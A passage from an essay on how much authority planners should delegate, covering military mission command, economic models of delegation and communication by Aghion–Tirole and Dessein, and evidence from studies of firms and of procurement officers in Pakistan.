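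The detailed order would work better if the situation stayed the same and several units had to act at the same minute. The US Army therefore recommends tighter control for helicopter assaults, river crossings and breaching obstacles, and looser control for a pursuit. The right amount of control can change within one operation. A helicopter assault needs an exact timetable for the flight and landing but much less detail about what the troops should do on the ground.

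The US Army's manual includes an exchange of this kind from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he wanted him to break up Joseph Johnston's army, get as far as he could into enemy country and damage its resources for war. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent it six days later, promising not to let side issues distract him and to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks. Sherman evidently understood how his campaign would help the others. But this was an easy case, because both men were senior generals who already knew each other well.

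### More information at the top, or less need for it

In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld described nearly the same choice as Galbraith. An organization that is short of information can process more of it or arrange to need less. He thought these were the only options, and *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, opens by quoting him. But van Creveld went further than Galbraith in the extracts that Thomas Czerwinski reprinted in *Coping with the Bounds*. He claimed that dividing the task into parts, and giving each part to a unit that could handle it semi-independently, had proved superior in virtually every case. Adding channels to the centre makes the centre larger and more complicated.

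In the bridge example, the battalion commander needs to know whether the reserves have crossed, but not where each platoon is. Van Creveld still wanted regular reports in both directions, informal contacts, and commanders who looked for information that the routine reports left out. He called the means of doing this a "directed telescope", which could be a trusted officer sent to look.

In Vietnam, American commanders used helicopters to watch the fighting for themselves. While a company commander fought on the ground, his battalion commander circled overhead, with the brigade commander about a thousand feet higher and the division commander, and sometimes the corps commander, above him. Each of them wanted the company commander to tune in to his frequency and explain the situation. Van Creveld thought they did this because the normal reports were useless. Headquarters demanded so many statistics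 that troops reported whatever looked good. Even accurate figures were ambiguous, since fewer incidents could mean that the enemy was losing or that American troops weren't finding him. Headquarters' pressure for certainty produced bad information, partly because it gave troops a reason to invent it.

In *The Art of Action*, Bungay applies the argument to businesses and describes three gaps between plans, actions and outcomes. CustomerThink's *Book Recommendation* and strategy+business' *Closing Implementation Gaps* summarize the usual reactions to these gaps and the answers he drew from Moltke.

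| Gap | What falls short | Usual reaction | Moltke's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (outcomes and plans) | Planners know less than they would like | Collect more data | Plan only as far ahead as circumstances allow |
| Alignment (plans and actions) | People don't do what planners want | Write more detailed instructions | Explain the intent and let people choose how to carry it out |
| Effects (actions and outcomes) | Actions don't achieve what planners expected | Add more controls | Let people adjust their actions within the intent |

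Bungay thought that a good statement of intent makes clear what to sacrifice when aims conflict. If a company wants 5 per cent sales growth and a 15 per cent margin, a salesman needs to know whether to accept an order that would bring 6 per cent growth but cut the margin to 12 per cent. The head of one technology company told all his staff that growth was the ultimate aim, but that a new technology platform took priority if the two conflicted. When a country manager asked to borrow engineers from the platform for a few months, the man in charge of them refused. The two settled it in a five-minute phone call, without asking anyone's approval. A subgoal can have a test of completion and still leave this kind of conflict unresolved. Whether a planner can safely tell a short-horizon AI worker the wider purpose is a separate question.

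Bungay also claimed that Moltke had escaped the trade-off between autonomy and alignment, because a commander whose subordinates understand the aim can give them more freedom. That holds when people go wrong because they don't know the aim, but not when they know it and want something else. A salesman on commission may understand that the platform comes first and still promise a customer the engineers' time. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, explaining the aim lowers the cost of poor information but does little about the cost of conflicting aims.

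### What has to be in place before the order

A mission order can be short because the army has already taught the people who receive it a great deal. The US Army tells commanders not to repeat anything that standard procedures cover, and at the lowest levels it relies on drills that soldiers have practised together. As at NUMMI, people need a lot of standardization before they can use discretion well. A company commander can improvise at the ford partly because he knows how his platoons will behave there.

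Subordinates must also be competent and know the wider aim. The US Army expects them to understand the intent of commanders two levels up. Trust must be mutual, because commanders delegate more to people whose judgement they have tested, and subordinates take the initiative only if they expect support when a decision turns out badly. The German army encouraged initiative by treating indecision as worse than a wrong decision. Competence and knowledge of the aim address information costs, while trust addresses motivation costs, so an army that explains its intent clearly can still have officers who are afraid to act on it.

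The amount of freedom subordinates have under mission command therefore varies. The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business* quotes a German rule under which orders should give subordinates as much freedom as suits their professional knowledge and dependability, the situation, and the teamwork required. Australian doctrine has gone further and now treats command as a spectrum from detailed instructions to mission command, a change that the Australian Army Research Centre's *Paying Mission Command Bill* discusses.

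Armies have found mission command much easier to adopt as doctrine than to practise. In *Transforming Command* (2011), Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies and attributed this gap mainly to culture. They had imported the doctrine from a German army whose officer education and attitude to mistakes differed from their own. The American army also had a strong managerial tradition that favoured central planning. Israel's army had practised something like mission command in its early wars without much formal doctrine, but the habit weakened during later decades of occupation duty.

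US Army leaders have admitted to the same problem. In the army's *TRADOC CG Emphasizes the Importance of Mission Command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders thought that years of mandatory training had left junior ones with few chances to lead. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, gives a similar account of bureaucracy at army bases. An officer who spends years asking permission for routine matters is unlikely to stop asking in combat, much as a factory worker may not dare to pull the andon cord he has been given.

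### When headquarters can see everything

*In-Depth Briefing* points out that in the early nineteenth century, orders to Royal Navy ships could take weeks to arrive, so captains had to decide for themselves. Faster communications might remove that need and make mission command obsolete. German officers argued about this between the world wars, and some thought radio had reduced the need for independence. Stahel's 2025 review suggests that they were partly right. It summarizes a study by the historian Marco Sigg, who examined three German divisions in the Second World War and found relatively little mission command at the tactical level. Sigg attributed this to better communications and to commanders who led from the front, where they could see for themselves and give orders directly.

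Those commanders were at least close to the fighting. In 1996, Czerwinski worried that the US Army's planned digital battlefield, with more than 1,200 computers in a single reinforced brigade, would tempt generals to direct everyone personally. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* later argued that live drone footage and easy communications had moved decisions several levels above where they belonged. Senior officers intervened because they could, and subordinates learned to wait for them.

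Better equipment doesn't necessarily make central control faster, either, because headquarters staff still have to make sense of the information they receive. The air tasking order, which schedules aircraft for their missions, took 24 hours to produce during the Vietnam War but 72 to 96 hours in the Gulf War of 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*. The campaigns differed in other ways, so technology may not have caused the slowdown, but it didn't prevent it.

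*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* is more hopeful, and argues that AI can support mission command by condensing large amounts of data, which might reduce the burden on headquarters. But a person or program still has to choose what to leave out, as Taylor's assistants did when they marked up reports for the manager. The condensed data could also go to the company commander at the ford, which would strengthen the case for letting him decide.

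Sigg's finding fits the view that decisions move upwards when those at the top can see more. It is a weaker guide to future wars, in which an enemy may jam the radios. *In-Depth Briefing* reports that researchers for the British Army expect a more dispersed battlefield with more isolated commanders, who will need mission command more. A company that has always received live instructions will have had little practice at managing without them.

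### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence comes from battles that historians chose after they knew who had won. In the wars of 1864 to 1871, observers credited young Prussian officers with making up for their superiors' mistakes. But many officers weren't yet acting on their own initiative. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870, one general wrote that he kept having to tell his subordinates to act independently. Terence Zuber argues in *The Moltke Myth* (2008) that training, weapons and doctrine explain Prussia's victories better than Moltke's genius does. Nobody has compared similar units that fought under the two kinds of order, as Trist and colleagues compared two coal faces.

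Attempts to measure fighting power haven't settled the matter. The American soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy calculated that German ground troops in the Second World War inflicted casualties at a rate about 50 per cent higher than they suffered from British and American opponents. John Sloan Brown, another soldier and historian, objected that Dupuy's sample contained too many elite German divisions. Bungay points to the 300,000 casualties that the remains of the German army inflicted on Soviet forces around Berlin in 1945, but an army attacking a defended city usually suffers heavily. Even if German troops did fight better, it is harder to credit mission command, since Sigg found little of it at the level where most of the fighting took place.

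Historians also tend to judge initiative by its results. At Königgrätz in 1866, two Austrian generals advanced on their own initiative and exposed their flanks, which helped Moltke win. Moltke refused to blame them. He thought they could have reversed the result if they had attacked earlier in the day or if the rest of the Austrian army had supported them. The same decision could therefore be judged bold or uncoordinated, depending on what other people did.

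Sigg found that mission command was much more common among senior German commanders, who regularly used it to go well beyond their orders. In the Second World War, some of them followed their own operational preferences and claimed to be carrying out an order "to destroy the enemy". In the nineteenth century, the normal-tacticians had worried about this sort of indiscipline. A brief-back could not have prevented it, because these officers understood what their superiors wanted.

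## Formal and real authority in economic models

The German commanders who followed their own preferences had no right to choose the aim of a campaign, but in practice they chose it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a decision may keep formal authority over it and still approve whatever her subordinate proposes.

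Aghion and Tirole worked out when a manager does better to give a subordinate the right to decide. She can decide with less knowledge or leave the decision to someone whose aims may differ from hers, a trade-off similar to Jensen and Meckling's. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, what people know depends on how hard they look, which depends on who will decide.

### Who looks and who decides

Suppose a planner and a machinist have to choose a method for making a new part. Economists would call the planner the principal and the machinist the agent. The methods all look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one at random. The method that is best for the planner brings her a gain of *B*, and the one that is best for the machinist, perhaps because it is easier on his back, brings him a private gain of *b*.

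The planner and the machinist investigate separately. With probability *E*, the planner learns what every method is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The machinist does the same with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by making more effort. The machinist's favourite method also suits the planner with probability *α*, and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. Her favourite suits him with probability *β*.

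If the planner keeps authority, she uses her favourite method whenever she has found it. If only the machinist has found anything, she accepts his proposal, since it might suit her and can't hurt her. Her expected payoff is

*EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of E*

If she delegates, the machinist uses his favourite whenever he has found it, and takes her suggestion only when he has found nothing. Her payoff is then

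*eαB + (1 − e)EB − the cost of E*

The planner and the machinist each search until a slightly better chance of success is only just worth the extra effort. When the planner decides, success raises her expected benefit from *eαB*, which she would get by relying on the machinist, to *B*. The machinist's success matters only if she finds nothing. Delegating the decision to him reverses their positions.

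| | What the planner gains from success | What the machinist gains from success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner decides | (1 − *αe*)*B* | (1 − *E*)*b* |
| Machinist decides | (1 − *e*)*B* | (1 − *βE*)*b* |

Delegation therefore makes the machinist search harder, because nobody can overrule him, and the planner search less.

To put numbers on this, let both gains be 1, let effort cost *E²* and *e²*, and let *β* equal *α*. The marginal costs are then 2*E* and 2*e*. When the planner decides, 2*E* = 1 − *αe* and 2*e* = 1 − *E*, which gives

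*E = (2 − α)/(4 − α)* and *e = 1/(4 − α)*

When the machinist decides, the two values change places.

| | *E* | *e* | Planner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.8, planner decides | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.391 |
| *α* = 0.8, machinist decides | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.398 |
| *α* = 0.5, planner decides | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.327 |
| *α* = 0.5, machinist decides | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.296 |

Delegating raises the planner's payoff here once *α* is above about 0.7, although at *α* = 1 it makes no difference who decides. The gain is never more than about 2 per cent, whereas delegating at *α* = 0.5 lowers her payoff by 9 per cent. The percentages would differ with other effort costs, but on these numbers a planner who isn't sure how far she and the machinist agree should keep the decision.

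### When effort doesn't change

Now hold both efforts fixed and subtract the payoff from delegating from the payoff from keeping authority. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

*eE(1 − α)B*

Who has authority affects which method is used only when both people have found an answer, which happens with probability *eE*, and they want different methods, which happens with probability 1 − *α*. In that case the planner does at least as well by keeping authority, so delegating can't help the planner if nobody's effort changes.

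This holds even if the planner's own effort can change. If the agent's effort stays the same, she could keep authority, make whatever effort she would have made after delegating, and do at least as well. So in this model delegation can benefit her only if it makes the agent try harder.

In the example with *α* = 0.8, handing over the decision would lower the planner's payoff by 0.023 if she and the machinist both searched as hard as before. She gains overall because the machinist searches harder, which adds 0.027, and she searches less, which adds another 0.004 after subtracting the value of what she no longer finds out. Before counting her effort, the methods they use are worth slightly less to her on average than they were, 0.495 compared with 0.531, but she accepts this because she spends less time looking for them.

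This argument for delegation depends on motivation. A machinist who expects the planner to overrule him has less reason to look for a better method. In this model, the planner has no reason to hand over the decision to a worker, human or AI, who would look just as hard either way.

But the model leaves out most of the information costs of separate planning. The machinist's proposal reaches the planner immediately and intact, however tacit his knowledge is, and she can use it without understanding it. Nobody waits in a queue for an answer, as workers do in Garicano's hierarchy. Delegation could still be worthwhile for avoiding these costs, even when effort is fixed. In the basic version, the agent also doesn't respond to money, and nobody can describe the projects well enough in advance to write them into a contract.

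Aghion and Tirole also assume that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal. They note that if an agent with formal authority might sometimes make a very bad decision, the principal should keep that authority. A small chance of a disaster could easily outweigh a 2 per cent gain.

### Authority on paper

A principal who keeps formal authority may still have very little control. Suppose the agent always finds his favourite project, so that *e* is 1, and *α* is still 0.8. The principal now gains only 0.2 from finding the answer herself, so she sets *E* at 0.1. Nine times out of ten she approves a proposal without knowing whether it suits her, and one in five of those proposals doesn't. Her choice is rational, because with an agent this good, the effort of checking more would outweigh the benefit.

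Aghion and Tirole found that a principal can benefit from being too busy to check her subordinates' work. If she supervises more people, she knows less about each one's work and overrules them less often, so they search harder. She therefore does best with more subordinates than she would choose if their effort didn't respond to supervision. She would do better still to spend the extra time away from work, but her subordinates wouldn't believe she would stay away. This advantage disappears with agents whose effort is fixed, and overload then only does harm, as it did for Galbraith's managers. The advantage also doesn't apply to Toyota's team leaders, who need free time because workers call them for help.

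Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, a principal who investigates for a long time loses much of the profit, so she checks quickly or not at all. External examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished are in much the same position, because by then they usually have to accept it. A principal can also build a reputation for overruling people only in important matters, or let them start work without approval. Stopping them later is costly, so she will do so only if the project is bad enough.

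In the usual economic models of monitoring, more supervision makes people behave better. Those models assume that everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling money. They apply to an inspector who checks whether a machinist used the prescribed speed. Aghion and Tirole studied work in which nobody yet knows the right answer, and there more supervision discourages the agent from looking for it. For example, a machinist has less reason to look for a new method if a planner might reject it.

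The agent may also hide what he already knows about which projects are worth investigating. If the principal keeps authority and her aims are far enough from his, he is better off saying nothing, because an informed principal is more likely to overrule him. Once he has authority, he is happy to tell her, since her advice can only help him. Taylor's machinists had a similar reason to keep quiet about how fast they could work.

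### When a biased report loses information

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) gives a different reason to delegate. In its model, the agent is already better informed than the principal, so she doesn't need to encourage him to search. But he wants something slightly different from what she wants, so she can't take his reports at face value. The model builds on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which worked out how much a biased expert can credibly tell a decision-maker.

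Suppose the best setting for a lathe is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The machinist knows it, but the planner doesn't. The planner wants exactly that setting, and her loss is the square of any error. The machinist always wants a setting 0.1 higher. If she believed the settings he reported, he would add 0.1 to each. She would realize this and subtract 0.1, he would then add more, and soon she could learn nothing from his reports.

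Sobel and Crawford showed that the machinist can still tell the planner which of several ranges the best setting lies in. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 0.4, four times his bias. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, so only two fit between 0 and 1, divided at 0.3. The planner chooses the midpoint of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the upper. When the best setting is 0.3, the machinist wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. He prefers 0.15 when the best setting is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

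Over a range of length *L*, choosing the midpoint gives an average squared error of *L²*/12. The planner's expected loss is therefore

*0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031*

If the planner lets the machinist choose, his choice is always 0.1 higher than she wants, and her loss is 0.01. If she chooses 0.5 without asking him, her loss is 0.083. If she asks him and then decides herself, her loss is about 0.03, or about three times her loss when he decides.

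Dessein showed more generally that the principal should delegate unless her aims and the agent's differ too much relative to her uncertainty. In this example, the machinist's reports become worthless once his bias reaches 0.25, but delegation is still better until about 0.29. Beyond that, the planner should ignore him and choose 0.5.

He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But a limit she sets in advance can help. If the planner forbids any setting above 0.9, the machinist can't go too high when the best setting is near the top of the scale, and the planner's loss falls from 0.010 to about 0.009. The railway line in the order to take the bridge was such a limit.

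The advantage of delegation also depends on what the planner has to decide. *Accept or Reject* examines a principal who can only approve a project or turn it down. If she has no information of her own, taking the agent's advice leads to the same outcome as letting him decide. A planner who passes or fails finished work is closer to that principal than to one who decides how to run a lathe.

The information loss in the lathe example comes entirely from the difference in aims, since it takes no effort to learn the best setting or to send or understand a report. A machinist who wanted the same setting as the planner would tell her the exact figure, and it wouldn't matter which of them decided.

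A planner can also lose information because her form is too coarse, even when the machinist has no bias. If the form allows only two answers, "lower half" and "upper half", her expected loss is 0.021, twice what it would be if she let the biased machinist choose. With three equal ranges, it falls to 0.009, slightly less than if the biased machinist chose. So a planner may do better by letting a biased worker decide than by deciding herself from an honest worker's answers on a crude form, but improving the form may also solve the problem.

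### Two divisions that have to fit together

So far there has been only one decision. A planner usually has many that affect each other, and coordinating them was one of the better reasons for having a planning room. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, examined a company with two divisions. Each manager knows his own local conditions, *θ*, and each division needs a decision, *d*, that suits those conditions but also matches the other division's decision. The first division loses

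*(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²*

where *δ* is the importance of coordination. The second division's loss has the same form. Each manager puts a weight *λ* on his own division's profit and 1 − *λ* on the other's, so at *λ* = ½ he cares equally about both and at *λ* = 1 only about his own. Either the managers talk to each other and then make one decision each, or they report to headquarters, which wants the highest total profit and makes both decisions.

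Letting division managers decide can work better than letting headquarters decide, even when coordination is very important. The more headquarters cares about coordination, the more it compromises between the two divisions, and the more each manager exaggerates his own conditions to pull the compromise his way. When managers decide for themselves, they pay more attention to each other and exaggerate less as coordination becomes more important.

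Alonso and colleagues' formulas show how large this effect can be when managers care only about their own divisions. When coordination matters little (*δ* = 0.1), headquarters misses roughly 3 per cent of the variation in each manager's conditions, while the other manager misses 23 per cent. When coordination matters much more (*δ* = 10), the figures are 14 and 15 per cent. Headquarters is always better informed than the other manager, but its lead almost disappears when coordination matters most.

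Decentralization is therefore better when *λ* is between ½ and 17/28 (about 0.61), however important coordination is. It is also better when coordination matters very little, so headquarters should decide only if coordination is fairly important and the managers are fairly biased.

The differences are small, however. If the variances of the two divisions' conditions add up to 1 and *δ* is 1, fully biased managers together lose 0.50 when they decide and 0.46 when headquarters decides. With *λ* at 0.6, the losses are 0.420 and 0.421. At that level of agreement, the extra salaries at headquarters would probably matter more than the quality of the decisions.

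Alonso and colleagues give General Motors as an example of coordination without central control. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, without reducing the division managers' authority. The case for decentralization depends on this kind of communication between divisions.

The model leaves out some of the main problems of a real planning room. Headquarters is unbiased and never overloaded, and the managers learn their local conditions without effort. The managers can send only one round of messages, and they can't base pay on the messages or commit in advance to how they will use them.

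Rantakari (2008), in *Governing Adaptation*, extended a very similar model to unequal divisions. When coordination matters much more to one division than to the other, it can be best to treat them differently. For example, a small division developing a new product can have its own authority while headquarters closely manages the established ones. In other cases one manager should decide for both divisions and, other things being equal, it should be the one who cares less about coordination. Either manager would coordinate the two decisions if he made both, but he might neglect the other division's local conditions. That neglect does less harm if the other division has less need to adapt.

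In his main analysis, Rantakari assumed that managers care only about their own divisions. With equal divisions, he found that central control was generally better once coordination was important enough. When he brought the managers' aims close enough together, decentralization was always better. In both models, the case for central control therefore depends on a conflict of aims as well as a need to coordinate. They can't show what happens when managers agree but have trouble explaining their circumstances to each other.

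*Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) models a principal who can give an informed agent control over one of two activities. In the model, sharing control can improve what the agent tells her if the activities are complements, but it makes communication worse if they are substitutes, in which case she should never share control.

### Why people hold on to authority

These principals give up authority whenever they gain by it. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested whether real people do so, in a laboratory game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. A principal first decided whether to keep authority or give it to an agent. Each then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of learning what all the projects were worth. More effort cost more money. One project was best for the principal and another for the agent.

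The principals delegated only about 40 per cent of the time when doing so would have earned them more. In most cases delegation would have earned them more even on their own forecasts of the agents' effort, so they weren't too pessimistic about the agents. They seem to have disliked the chance of being overruled. A principal who had delegated, found her best project and then watched the agent choose another was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who had found nothing, even if both had earned the same. In a version where the principal never learned anything after delegating, and so had nothing for the agent to overrule, people delegated significantly more often, although they gained less by it.

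Authority also changed effort more than the model predicted. People with authority searched harder than was in their own interest, and they didn't learn to search less. Depending on the version of the game, between 30 and 50 per cent of those without authority made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing and would nearly always have been profitable. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people were trying to avoid regret. A subordinate who works to find a good project and is then overruled may wish he hadn't bothered.

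The experiment supports the direction of Aghion and Tirole's predictions but suggests that they underestimated the loss of motivation in many people. "Effort" in the game was only a number people chose, so the experiment can't show how large that loss would be in a factory. It does separate two problems that usually occur together at work: the subordinate may lose interest, and the person in charge may refuse to delegate even when delegating would be worthwhile. The second problem lies with the planner, so it could persist even with workers who don't mind being overruled.

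### A human and an AI as alternatives

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) considers a principal who can give a decision to either a human agent or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what she wants, but she may also want the human to make the effort to learn what the options are worth. A human who expects the AI to decide has little reason to make that effort, much like a machinist who expects the planner to overrule him.

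When the principal needs the human's effort, she is therefore more likely to give him authority. She may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or choose a biased one, even though this makes the AI's own choices worse, because a less dependable AI leaves more decisions in which the human's knowledge could matter.

In their model, the principal has to motivate the human but not the AI. If she needed nothing from the human, she would have no reason to accept a worse AI to motivate him.

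## What data on firms and agencies show

The effect of a firm's structure is hard to measure because real firms choose their own structure, whereas in a model an economist can change who decides and hold everything else fixed. Suppose ten well-run firms earn 10 per cent on their capital and ten badly run ones earn 4 per cent, and that delegating decisions makes no difference to either. Eight of the well-run firms delegate, because they have capable people to delegate to, but only two of the badly run ones do. The firms that delegate will earn 8.8 per cent on average and the others 5.2 per cent. A researcher who can't see which firms are well run would wrongly conclude that delegation raises returns by 3.6 percentage points.

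Economists call this the identification problem. The bias can also go the other way, for example if firms delegate decisions when their markets become difficult. A comparison is more reliable when something other than the firm's own judgement, such as a lottery or a government rule, determines who has authority. Failing that, researchers can compare how firms with different existing structures fared in the same shock. Most evidence on decentralization is weaker than what either of these methods provides.

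### What the surveys measure

*The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) provides the best-known measure of how much plant managers can decide for themselves. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturing firms in 12 countries. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without asking headquarters, and who really made decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing.

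The interviewers scored the last three answers from 1, if headquarters decided everything, to 5, if the plant manager had complete power. A manager who needed a sign-off that headquarters had never refused scored 4, and one who got it about 80 per cent of the time scored 3. The score is therefore closer to Aghion and Tirole's real authority than to the authority shown on the organization chart. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing, so they couldn't score it higher because it had had a good year.

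The scores are still noisy. Bloom and his co-authors interviewed 72 of the firms twice, the second time with a different interviewer and a manager from a different plant, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.51. If all the disagreement were error, a simple comparison of decentralization with performance would understate the true relationship by about half. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in how a firm treats its plants.

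A bigger limitation is that these questions are about managers. A plant manager who can invest, hire and choose products without asking anyone would get the top score even if he ran his plant as Taylor prescribed, with written instructions for every machinist. Most of the statistical evidence therefore concerns how much headquarters delegates to plant managers, and provides little direct information about how much planning is left to machinists.

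### Which firms delegate

*Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2007) starts from a choice much like Jensen and Meckling's. Headquarters can rely on public information or leave the decision to a manager who knows more but may use his knowledge for his own ends. When few firms have tried a technology, the manager may be the only person with any idea how it will work. As more firms try it, headquarters can learn from their results and needs him less.

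They therefore expected more delegation in firms close to the technological frontier, in firms whose environments varied more, and in young firms, which have less of their own history to learn from. They found all three patterns in three sets of data on French and British firms in the 1990s. These correlations show which firms delegate, but not whether delegating raises profits. They also show why the identification problem is serious. Young firms with new technology differ from old firms with familiar technology in many ways that affect profits, so comparing the profits of firms that delegate with those of firms that don't wouldn't isolate the effect of delegation.

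Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen added trust. In their version of Garicano's model, a plant manager handles a share *F* of the problems and gets a share *λ* of those right, while the chief executive handles the rest without mistakes. The share of problems that somebody solves correctly is

*1 − F(1 − λ)*

If the plant manager handles 80 per cent of the problems when *λ* is 0.75, the manager will handle 96 per cent when it is 0.95. A chief executive who trusts her managers will therefore delegate more. Because fewer problems reach her, she can also run more plants, as in Garicano's formula for the number of workers one planner can support.

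They measured trust with a survey that asked whether most people can be trusted, and matched each firm to the region of its headquarters, or to the country if it was a foreign multinational. Where trust was one standard deviation (12 percentage points) higher, decentralization was 0.15 of a standard deviation higher. The figure fell to 0.07 after they allowed for firm size, workers' education, country, industry and other factors. Going from Assam in India, where 13 per cent of people trusted others, to Norrland in Sweden, where 76 per cent did, would raise a firm's decentralization score by 0.37 of a standard deviation. Trust mattered mainly when the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant. When the chief executive worked at the same site, the estimate was less than a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, presumably because she could see what the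 plant manager was doing.

A trusting region may differ from other regions in many ways, so they also looked at plants owned by foreign multinationals. A Swedish company's plant in California would typically be more decentralized than a French company's plant there, even though both face the same local conditions. The pattern held when they compared pairs of countries by how much people in one trusted people from the other, and when they used only the part of that trust predicted by religious similarity. This last test assumes that religious similarity affects a plant's organization only through trust. I'm less sure of that, because people from similar cultures may also find it easier to explain things to each other.

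So "trust" may include some information costs. In the model, *λ* could be low because the plant manager takes bribes from equipment sellers or because he makes honest mistakes, and the chief executive responds the same way in both cases. The survey can't distinguish the two causes. Better training might prevent the mistakes but probably not the bribes.

### Thirty-six steel lines

Shop-floor data are harder to find. One source is MacDuffie's study of car plants. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) is another, and covers 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies. The lines were so alike that differences between products or processes complicated comparisons much less than in most industries.

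Some production lines had narrow jobs, strict work rules, close supervision and hourly pay, which was close to Taylor's system except for the pay. Others had teams, flexible job assignments, training, employment security and incentive pay. The lines with the full set of new practices were substantially more productive. But according to the 1995 version of the study, companies that adopted only one of the practices gained nothing.

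Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) argued that the lines were too similar for the benefits of the new practices to differ much, so the companies that hadn't adopted them must have found it harder to change. Companies had to learn about the practices and overcome resistance from managers and workers who had spent years under the old ones. In line with this, the youngest plants were considerably more likely to have the new practices. This explanation makes the productivity gap more credible, because a company that held back for fear of a fight with its workers might still have gained a lot from the practices. But young plants may also have newer equipment and people who chose to work there, so the practices may not account for the whole gap.

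Like MacDuffie's study, this one compared whole sets of practices, so it can't separate the effects of better motivation from those of better information. It does suggest that a company shouldn't expect much from telling narrowly trained, closely supervised workers that they are now a team.

### Decentralized firms in the Great Recession

If separating planning from execution slows adaptation, it should do the most harm when conditions change suddenly. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) tests this most directly. It compares firms that had delegated more power to local managers before the Great Recession of 2008–09 with firms that had delegated less, using interview data from ten OECD countries and administrative data on American establishments.

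There were reasonable arguments for either result. On the localist view, turbulence makes local information more valuable, so decentralized firms should do better. On the centralist view, a crisis requires tough decisions that only headquarters will make. Few plant managers, for example, would recommend closing their own plant.

The evidence favored the localist view, because decentralized firms outperformed centralized ones in the sectors that the crisis hit hardest. Aghion and his co-authors used a sector's export growth and the durability of its products to estimate how hard the crisis hit it, since customers can put off buying a new machine more easily than food. Other measures of turbulence, based on how often products came and went and how much share prices moved, also supported the localist view.

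This is stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison, for two reasons. The firms chose their structures before the crisis, so none of them counts as decentralized because it reorganized in response. The analysis also tests whether decentralized firms had a larger advantage where the shock was worse. If those firms simply had better managers, they should have been ahead in less affected sectors too. But good managers may matter more in a crisis, which would produce the same pattern even if decentralization had no effect.

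Motivation could also explain the result. A plant manager who fears that the firm will go bankrupt has more reason to want what headquarters wants, so delegating to him becomes safer when conditions get worse. Aghion and his co-authors checked this explanation, along with changes in the cost of coordination, and concluded that neither accounted for their result. So the study supports the claim that distant planners lose money when local facts change quickly. The researchers also wrote that decentralization would be the wrong choice in many environments.

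In an earlier version of the study, Aghion and colleagues estimated that such differences between firms accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in growth between countries after the crisis. I put much less weight on this figure, because countries also differed in their banks, housing markets and government responses.

### Buyers in Pakistan and engineers in Nigeria

Assigning authority at random makes it possible to isolate its effect, but few organizations will agree to it. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran such an experiment with government procurement officers in Pakistan, who buy supplies with the approval of monitors. Some officers received more autonomy from their monitors, and some received performance pay.

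Autonomy alone lowered the prices that officers paid by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect on average, but it lowered prices where the monitor didn't cause delays.

Whether autonomy or a bonus worked better depended on whether the monitor or the officer was causing the trouble. An officer whose monitor delays his requests can do little to earn a bonus, because he still has to wait. An officer whose monitor approves promptly can respond to the bonus but has less to gain from autonomy. A government that tried only one of these remedies on a mixed group of offices could easily have misjudged what was wrong with its officers.

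The experiment also bears on Aghion and Tirole's prediction that people search harder once nobody can overrule them. Officers with more autonomy did spend more time on procurement, but prices fell only where monitors had been causing delays. Extra effort alone therefore doesn't explain the savings, and removing the delays seems to have been essential. In Garicano's hierarchy, delays arise when a willing planner has too many questions to answer. Here the monitors, like the officers, had motives of their own, so the delays that held up the worker came at least partly from the approver's motivation.

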